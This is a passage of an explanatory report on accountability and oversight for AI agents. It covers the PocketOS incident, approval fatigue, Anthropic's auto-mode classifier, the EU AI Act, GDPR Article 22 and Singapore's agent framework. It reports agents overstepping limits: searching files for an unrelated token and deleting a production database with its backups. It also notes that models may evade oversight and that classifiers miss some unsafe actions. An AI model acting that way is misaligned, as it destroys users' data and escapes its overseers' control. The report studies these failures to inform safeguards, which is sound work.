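| PocketOS, the user | The task, the project's written rules, where it kept the token, any backups held elsewhere | Blames Cursor and Railway; would not have stored the token had it known the token's reach; has contacted lawyers |
| Cursor, the agent product | The runtime, including which commands need approval | Advertises guardrails against destructive calls, according to Crane; Tom's Hardware found no statement about the incident |
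| Anthropic, the model provider | The model's training | Tom's Hardware found no statement about the incident |
| Railway, the hosting provider | Token permissions, deletion, the backups attached to each volume | Admits that its API, the interface through which programs send it commands, had no delay on deletion, and has added one |

Crane and Railway disagree most about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab answers that tokens with narrower powers existed. He concedes, though, that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. On this evidence, Railway set a dangerous default and PocketOS accepted it without knowing it was dangerous.

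Both posts also direct a good deal of attention to the agent, one through its confession and the other through a title about what "your AI wants". *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) is more useful on accountability. It observes that PocketOS reportedly had written rules against touching production, but that nothing technical enforced them at two points: the agent could read a powerful token in an unrelated file, and one call removed the data along with its backups. People at PocketOS and Railway could have changed either of these before April. (Whether a court would make any of them pay is a separate matter, on which the law discussed under Air Canada's chatbot gives PocketOS little certainty.)

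### Limiting what one call can do

The principle of *least privilege* is that each program should have only the permissions its job requires, so a token for managing domains should only be able to manage domains. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. This call would have failed with a token limited to staging. But Abdelwahab describes only limits on where a token works and doesn't mention limits on which operations it can perform. If PocketOS had made a project token for its production domains, that token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

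Railway now steers agents towards a connection that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Separating test and production systems is supposed to confine mistakes to the test system. PocketOS had separate environments, but the agent working in one could read a credential for the other, so they were separate on Railway's dashboard but not on the developer's machine. At Replit, an agent in development also deleted data from the production database, according to a post by the company's chief executive listed in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had confused a production database with a test one, and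 that backups saved only part of the data.

Delayed deletion, or soft delete, hides the data but keeps it for a set period. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume, while its API erased one immediately. The API now waits too. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so with the delay in place he could probably have ended the outage before Saturday's customers arrived. A delay wouldn't help if an agent overwrote every price in the database with a wrong one, because nothing would be deleted.

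That error calls for a backup that the agent can't access with its credentials. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer asks for them, but he doesn't say which copy it restored for PocketOS. A customer can't sensibly rely on a copy that its provider takes more than 30 hours to confirm, so PocketOS needed its own recent backup under a separate login.

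Some actions cannot be reversed by restoring a stored copy. The best remaining option is a *compensating call*, a second action that offsets the first, such as charging a customer again after a mistaken refund. Compensation tends to be incomplete. After PocketOS restored its old backup, its newest customers were missing from its database but remained in Stripe, its payment service, which kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

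*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that the evidence for containment practices like these comes from incident reports, with no controlled comparison. That leaves it uncertain how much each practice helps, but it's a weak reason to wait, since limiting a token's permissions takes very little effort.

### Approval before execution

A runtime can also hold a call until a person approves it. Crane criticises Railway for not asking for confirmation, but he doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask him before running commands. If it had asked, the prompt might well have shown the raw command. A careful reader would have stopped at `volumeDelete`, because nobody had requested a deletion. But the command identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`, so the reader couldn't have told from it that the volume held production data.

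*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A few reports evidently involved both problems. Since the study collected only cases of damage, it can't show how often approval prevents damage.

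Reading every prompt would also take a lot of time. Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day at 9.5 calls each, about the average in τ-Banking, and a person spends 30 seconds on each call:

$$1{,}000 \times 9.5 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 285{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 79 \text{ hours}$$

That is a full day's work for ten people. It is an upper bound, because some calls only read data and need no approval, but even if only half the calls need approval, the company needs five people. Spending six seconds on each call would cut the total to about 16 hours, but it would put the reviewers back in the position of the clerk who sees only the amount.

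People seem to respond to this load by approving almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The 93% figure doesn't prove fatigue by itself, since most of the proposed actions may have deserved approval. The more important figure is the share of bad actions that people approve, which Anthropic doesn't report.

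Other limited evidence points the same way. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before an experiment. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company that treats a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust could therefore give its agents more freedom because its staff are tired.

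Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on what people do.

| Measure | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval, users with under 50 sessions | About 20% | Claude Code sessions |
| Full automatic approval, users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% | Claude Code sessions |
| Interruptions by newer users | 5% | Turns, each running from when the agent starts work to when it stops |
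| Interruptions by more experienced users | About 9% | Turns |
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% | Tool calls |
| A person involved in some way | 73% | Tool calls |
| Apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | Tool calls |

The last three rows come from 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers. Claude classified the calls using the surrounding conversation. When Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. A person who was "involved in some way" also did not necessarily approve the particular call. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to reverse.

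The 0.8% is a reassuringly small share, but it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. A deeper problem is that whether a call is irreversible depends on the system that receives it. In April, deleting a Railway volume was permanent through the API but reversible through the dashboard, and a model could not have identified that difference from the conversation.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, and it opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. It sells the agent, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but the 79 hours support its argument. However, nobody will interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds, so monitoring can replace approval only where someone can still undo the action or where the action is delayed long enough for someone to stop it.

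### Approving only the risky calls

Under selective approval, software lets ordinary calls through and holds the few that look dangerous for a person to review, but it is difficult to pick out the right calls. If 0.8% of the company's 9,500 daily calls were irreversible, a person would have 76 to review, which would take 38 minutes at 30 seconds each.

A company can use fixed rules to settle some of the decisions about which calls need a person's approval. It can allow every read-only call and let the agent run freely in a sandbox, an isolated area from which its commands can't reach other systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, and adds that sandboxing works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

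Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model as a classifier to check the remaining calls, except file reads and edits inside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own remarks, which might persuade it. A quick first pass flags suspicious calls, and a slower second pass reasons about those. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops and asks the user.

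Anthropic's list of actions to block includes searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error, which closely resembles what the agent did in the PocketOS case. No user message asked for `volumeDelete`, which would also have been a simple reason for the classifier to block it.

| Test of the classifier | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
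| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

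In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and a production database falls into that category.

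Cursor now has a similar feature. Its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in that mode include at least one interruption. These figures show how disruptive the feature is to users, but not how many harmful actions it lets through, which a deployer would need to know before relying on it.

Judging calls one at a time also overlooks how they relate to each other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tries to address this with an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. For PocketOS, such a screen might have shown that the token came from a file unrelated to the task, while a bare prompt would have shown only the last step.

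A company doesn't need a classifier to find the worst outcomes when they are known in advance. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't meet that requirement if the agent could look the name up. His others, such as a text message, would work as long as the agent can't access the phone. A small company rarely deletes a production volume, so someone there would probably read the message, particularly if it gave the volume's name and environment instead of a code.

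## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of some AI systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its detailed duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, and those duties haven't taken effect yet.

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission, the EU's executive body, had wanted the start to depend on when supporting standards were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead.

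### Classification by purpose

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

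The Act classifies an agent by its use, not its technical design. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one with the same design that handles refunds usually only has to tell customers they are dealing with AI. The shop's refund system and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably both fall outside the high-risk duties.

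A provider can't take an AI system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement can't change the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the American rules on clinical software, by contrast, a doctor's ability to check the advice can take a program out of regulation. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and it plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

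Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four ways to qualify. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
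- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour. Providers decide whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the system. A national authority can later overrule them, and can fine them if they misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

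### When a preparatory system starts to act

Suppose a city's housing benefit office buys a system that searches the benefit rules and shows a case worker the passages that bear on a claim. Over the next year, the supplier adds functions one at a time. (The office is invented.)

| Function | Write call? | Likely result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the relevant rules | No | Exempt as preparatory |
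| Files each document in a fixed folder | Yes | Exempt as procedural |
| Returns incomplete forms to claimants | Yes | Probably exempt as procedural |
| Recommends refusing a claim | No | High-risk |
| Stops a payment | Yes | High-risk |

The first three results closely follow examples from the European Commission. The fourth function loses the exemption because the Commission considers that a specific recommendation about a case plays a decisive role in the decision. This function probably also involves profiling, since the system has to evaluate the claimant's finances.

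The system therefore becomes high-risk before it can stop a payment. Whether it makes a write call doesn't by itself determine the classification, so a provider can't avoid high-risk status just by leaving such calls out. This approach works well for recommendations that staff always follow, which Rashid's criteria wrongly classify as harmless advice.

It is harder to argue that the third function is exempt. If the system wrongly classifies a form as incomplete and sends it back, a family could lose weeks of benefit even though nobody has refused its claim. The Commission's example is a system that flags such forms "to initiate their return", which does not specify whether a person sends them back.

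Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs. Authorities assess linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, and the draft expressly extends this to agents. For example, a program that makes recommendations and an agent that carries them out would be assessed together. But the draft is inconsistent about when components that only do clerical work lose their exemption. One paragraph removes it only if the linked components serve a high-risk purpose, while another could be read as removing it from any component of an agentic system.

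Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its reasons before putting the system on the market, but doesn't expressly require a new assessment each time the provider adds a tool. The supplier would still break the law by selling the fourth function without meeting the high-risk duties, but it could easily fail to notice because each addition looks small.

### A general assistant and its new tools (Article 25)

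The office might instead subscribe to a general-purpose assistant and have its own IT staff connect it to the benefit records and a tool that stops payments. The provider's description of the assistant then matters a great deal.

If the provider presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose, and the system would have been high-risk from the start. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising showed the assistant deciding benefit claims. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this as a welcome clarification, because it had been uncertain whether a provider could avoid the duties for high-risk systems by describing its product narrowly.

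If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded such uses, the responsibility moves to the office. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The office would need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment for a model it rents.

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply adequate technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The exclusion that keeps the provider out of the high-risk category can therefore also leave the office without help. A city that connected the tools anyway is partly to blame for this, but the family whose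 payments stop is not at fault.

It may be difficult to tell when a system's purpose has changed. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, an industry blog post, gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. A general assistant may already be connected to an office's records for an innocent reason, such as looking up addresses for letters. If a case worker then types, "Check whether this family still qualifies, and stop the payments if not," the office may have become the provider of a high-risk system without installing anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could usefully cover this case.

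Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a system that is already high-risk also becomes a provider. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that retrieving documents, or choosing a tool from a documented list, isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. A combination of tools that nobody anticipated could be one. This seems right, but it means an outdated document can change the rule the system applies in practice without triggering a new assessment.

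Article 25(4) also covers some tool suppliers, who usually have no provider duties of their own. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of the tools and components it builds in, setting out the information and technical help they will give it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear from the text how this works for an agent that finds a tool in a public catalogue halfway through a task, when no agreement could exist.

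### Automatic logs (Article 12)

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and check how it operates in use.

For the benefit system, these purposes seem to require a log of the claim, the passages retrieved, the exact tool call and its result. But the text doesn't mention passages or tool calls, and it doesn't require a record of the credential used or the state of the account before the call. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the requirements are more specific, and logs must include the period of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

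Nannini and colleagues also propose that providers save the agent's list of tools, its memory and its policies at set intervals. Without these records, an investigator who sees a change in behaviour can't distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in the system. Technical standards may specify what a log must contain, but the main drafts were unfinished when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

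Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an outside supplier runs the search tool, that supplier may control part of the record. Six months is also a short time for discovering mistakes in the claimant's favour, because they may go unreported.

### Human oversight (Article 14)

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists five abilities that the people assigned to oversight should have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares what these abilities mean when a case worker reads a recommendation and when a system stops payments within seconds.

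| Ability | Recommendation to a case worker | System that stops payments |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Check individual cases | Watch totals and alerts |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Resist approving out of habit | Relevant to calls held for approval |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read the recommendation and its sources | Read the log, usually afterwards |
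| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Ignore the recommendation | Restore the payment |
| Intervene or stop the system | Seldom needed | Prevents the next action |

The wording on automation bias specifically mentions advisory systems, which provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The power to disregard an output is also useful only if somebody receives the output before it has an effect. The powers to reverse an output and to stop the system are better suited to systems that act, but both have limits. For example, if the office restores a payment after the family has missed its rent, that won't undo an eviction notice.

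A stop button can also be too slow. Suppose 50 copies of the system run at once and each finishes a case in nine seconds. If a supervisor needs two minutes to notice a problem and press the button, the system will have finished about 667 cases by then. If one in 20 is wrong, about 33 families are affected. The Act requires the system to halt "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that state for a run that has stopped a payment but not yet sent the letter explaining how to appeal.

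The Act requires a person to approve an action beforehand in one area, remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. For other systems, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, but leaves open whether a person must approve an action beforehand. Nannini and colleagues infer that this depends on the provider's risk assessment. On their reading, reviewing actions afterwards isn't enough if an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk, so the provider would have to add a confirmation prompt or some other way to intervene in time.

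Sending every action to a reviewer isn't a good answer either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose, and the approval fatigue among users of coding agents supports this. Nannini and colleagues suggest that while the runtime holds a risky call for review, it should continue with any work that doesn't depend on the result. The benefit system could keep checking other documents while a case worker considers whether to stop the payment. This would reduce the pressure on reviewers to approve quickly, but not the number of calls they have to read.

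They also argue that the limits must be enforced outside the model. A model may have learned in training to evade oversight, so it may not wait for approval even when instructed to.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that human oversight arranged before an agent acts can also satisfy Article 14, in part because an agent whose workings people can inspect meets the requirement to understand and monitor the system. It is less clear who must arrange this oversight, because Article 14 places duties on providers while Article 26 requires deployers to assign the people who carry it out. For example, a provider that doesn't know a city's appeal procedure can't sensibly decide which tool calls the city's staff should approve.

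### Deployers' duties (Article 26)

The benefit office must use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it works. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

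The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This helps prevent an office from assigning oversight to a junior employee who has no power to stop anything. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per person. An office could argue that it complied by training a case worker thoroughly, even if it gave them only six seconds for each decision. A regulator could reply that "necessary support" includes enough time. That would be the better reading, but no court has confirmed it.

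Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Article 26 at least gives the case worker an argument against the employer, because an office that assigns oversight to someone without real authority has broken its own duty.

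The article may also apply to outdated documents. Deployers must ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data to include data that the system acquires directly and uses to produce an output, which seems to cover a passage retrieved from the office's document store. An expired benefit rule is hardly relevant to a current claim, so the office would probably be at fault for leaving it in the store. However, the text doesn't mention outdated data or document versions, and legislators may have been thinking of things like application forms rather than benefit rules.

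### Whether the Act covers more than advice

Much of the Act's text suggests that it can apply to agents without being rewritten, as well as to software that advises people. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. Annex III mentions revoking benefits, which is an action. The duty to inform people applies whether a system makes a decision or assists with one. Under Article 14, oversight should vary with the system's autonomy.

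Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* reports the European Commission's position that agents aren't a separate category and that the existing definitions can cover them. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes agents as executing actions, such as function calls, that may affect their environment.

The security company Netskope's blog post *Agents and the EU Act* objects that the Commission, when a lawmaker asked, never settled whether an agent's actions are "outputs". This probably makes little difference to the Act's definition of an AI system, because a tool call that stops a payment expresses a decision, and the definition lists decisions as outputs. It could matter more for the requirement that people be able to override or reverse an output. A provider might claim to have met that requirement by letting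 staff delete the text of a tool call from the log, even though the payment had already been stopped. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument, because it would make the requirement pointless.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved. It also finds the Act's accuracy requirement a poor fit for agents, because many of their tasks have no single correct answer. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to move to the layer that coordinates several agents, where risks can arise from how the agents interact. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that its provider can't trace. In April 2026 they called this the current legal position, but the delay gives most providers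 until December 2027 to solve the problem.

The Act's scope limits it more than its wording does. Its strongest duties depend on the field in which a system is used, so an agent that can delete a company's database may be subject to fewer duties than a program that only ranks job applicants. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires security measures for much of the software that falls outside these duties, but no EU law requires agents in this group to be safe in normal operation before they are sold. The revised Product Liability Directive can help some of the people these agents injure, but only after the injury.

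### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Claimants already have some protection before December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

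There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A city office that stopped housing benefit automatically would probably need to rely on the third.

An office might try to avoid Article 22 by having a case worker click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind OQ's credit score. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only informed lenders, who made the decisions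 themselves.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. It also noted that if only the lender made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require SCHUFA, which understood the score, to explain it, and the lender generally couldn't.

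The judgment shows that calling an output "advice" doesn't settle its legal status. If case workers accept almost every recommendation to refuse a claim, a court could well treat the recommendation as the decision. That could make the system's supplier answerable if the supplier runs the system and determines how the system uses the data, as SCHUFA did. The judgment concerned contracts, so applying it to public benefits would extend it, though the Court's reasoning fits those cases too.

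Article 22 covers only some of the actions an agent can take. It doesn't cover the deletion of a company's database, and a 120-dollar refund probably isn't significant enough to qualify. Where it does apply, an organisation can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority confirmed in its February 2026 guidance on agents that responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys the agent and determines its purpose.

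The Court gave no figure for how often people must follow an output to "draw strongly" on it, so the rate at which case workers reject recommendations could become important evidence.

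## Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it in January 2026 and published Version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework deals more directly than the EU's AI Act with which actions need a person's approval. The Act classifies a whole system by its purpose and mostly leaves that question open.

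### Limiting what an agent can do

IMDA advises an organisation to ask first whether a task needs an agent, because fixed code may do it better. If it does, the organisation should estimate how much harm a mistake could cause and how likely a mistake is. The harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and on whether anyone can undo the change. A mistake is more likely when the agent chooses its own steps or reads content from outside.

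One of the framework's examples is Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by its severity, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
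| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos leaves engineers out of the first group because it considers every action there reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, because if the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, the employee may read the files before Dayos withdraws the access.

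The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits in code to instructions in a prompt, so an organisation should block any tool it doesn't want the agent to use. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's platform. This reduces the risk from combinations of products that no supplier has tested together.

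### Agent identity

If an agent makes a payment using an employee's login, the log shows that the employee made it. IMDA therefore recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify, and that the organisation keep a central register of agents and their permissions. The log should show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person. Permissions should be narrow and temporary, and people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The agency calls managed identity a "foundational control layer", according to People Matters.

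The limit on access would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot never exceeded the employee's own permissions. The advice on ownership also has a gap, because IMDA lets an organisation link an agent's identity to a supervising agent instead of a person or department. Another program can't answer for anything in Bovens's sense, so the organisation would still need a person who can answer for the agents.

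IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems are poorly suited to agents that act for several people or create further agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents. Singapore's framework covers more topics, including staff training and the division of duties, but it lacks technical detail that NIST's work could eventually supply.

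Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, combines identity and permissions in its payroll agent. Before each month's payroll, its human resources director issues the agent a credential that lists the employee records it may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or bank account numbers, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. A ceiling on the total wouldn't by itself stop the agent from paying the wrong employee, but the company would know who had authorised the run.

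### Who does what

IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests how they and their suppliers could divide duties.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Senior managers | Decide permitted uses, limits on data and when to escalate problems |
| Product teams | Build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
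| Security teams | Set minimum safeguards and look for weaknesses |
| Users | Follow the rules, attend training and report faults |
| Model developers, platform and tool providers | Meet the terms of their contracts, which should cover matters such as security and performance |

PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. Unlike the shop in the refund example, the firm names an owner for the use case, who remains accountable for responsible use and for arranging human oversight.

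The last row is the weakest because the framework addresses deployers, and a tool provider has only the duties in its contract. If a supplier won't provide features such as logs of tool calls or keys with limited permissions, IMDA advises the deployer to consider another product or reduce the agent's access.

### Checkpoints for consequential actions

IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee everything that agents do. It recommends human approval at checkpoints of four kinds:

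- high-stakes decisions, such as a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

The second kind, read literally, includes every refund. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the shop's 200-dollar limit could be acceptable. The framework doesn't suggest an amount. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

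An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it proposes to back up a database to a file named after today's date and describes this as "a read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it would overwrite any backup with the same name from earlier that day. If someone had damaged the database in between, the last good copy would be lost, and a user who relied on the explanation would have approved it.

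IMDA also suggests that organisations monitor the reviewers by measuring how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low override rate is as ambiguous here as in LAAF, but very quick responses may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias.

### Tests and early use

IMDA advises organisations to test an agent before deployment to check that it calls the right tools, with the right inputs and in the right order. It recommends running each test several times, then introducing the agent gradually, keeping logs that nobody can delete, and reviewing significant changes such as a new model.

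Cyber Sierra, a company that built an agent to fill in security questionnaires from a client's documents, had a problem similar to the shop's outdated FAQ. In early development, the agent gave wrong answers based on expired documents. The team added version and expiry information to the document store so that ordinary code could exclude outdated material before the model received it. This would work for the shop only if somebody had recorded that the FAQ was out of date.

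Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a web browser. When an agent helped people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't require. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes judged those details relevant, or assumed it had to include all the information available to it. In another test, hostile chatbots sometimes got an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses.

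GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, at first only for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It has since begun extending them to other agencies. The rollout shows that a public body can follow the framework's advice to deploy agents gradually, but it does not show how many mistakes this prevents.

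The company examples are self-reported, and none compares failures before and after the organisation adopted the recommended controls. Several describe advisory systems. OCBC's private bank uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth comes from, and people make the shortlist and final selection when using X0PA's recruitment software. Both fit the assumptions behind rules for advisory systems, so they are weak evidence that the checkpoints work for agents that act. According to Computer Weekly, the agency was preparing separate guidelines on testing agents when it launched the framework.

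### What users should know

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their own work. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees also need training in how agents fail, and enough practice to do essential work without them.

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) is a separate guide on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Rashid tried. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) refers to that guide in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* and tells organisations to explain to staff when an action needs human approval. CSA also warns that safeguards for agents are still maturing.

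IMDA is less convincing when it suggests that an organisation could ask users to double-check all the information an agent gives them. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal refused to require a passenger to check one part of the airline's website against another. Checking also does not help a customer whose account the agent has already changed.

### Advice without penalties

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain accountable for their agents under other laws. The framework sets no penalties and does not settle who must compensate someone harmed by an agent. A claimant might cite it as evidence of what a careful deployer does, but a court would not have to accept it as such.

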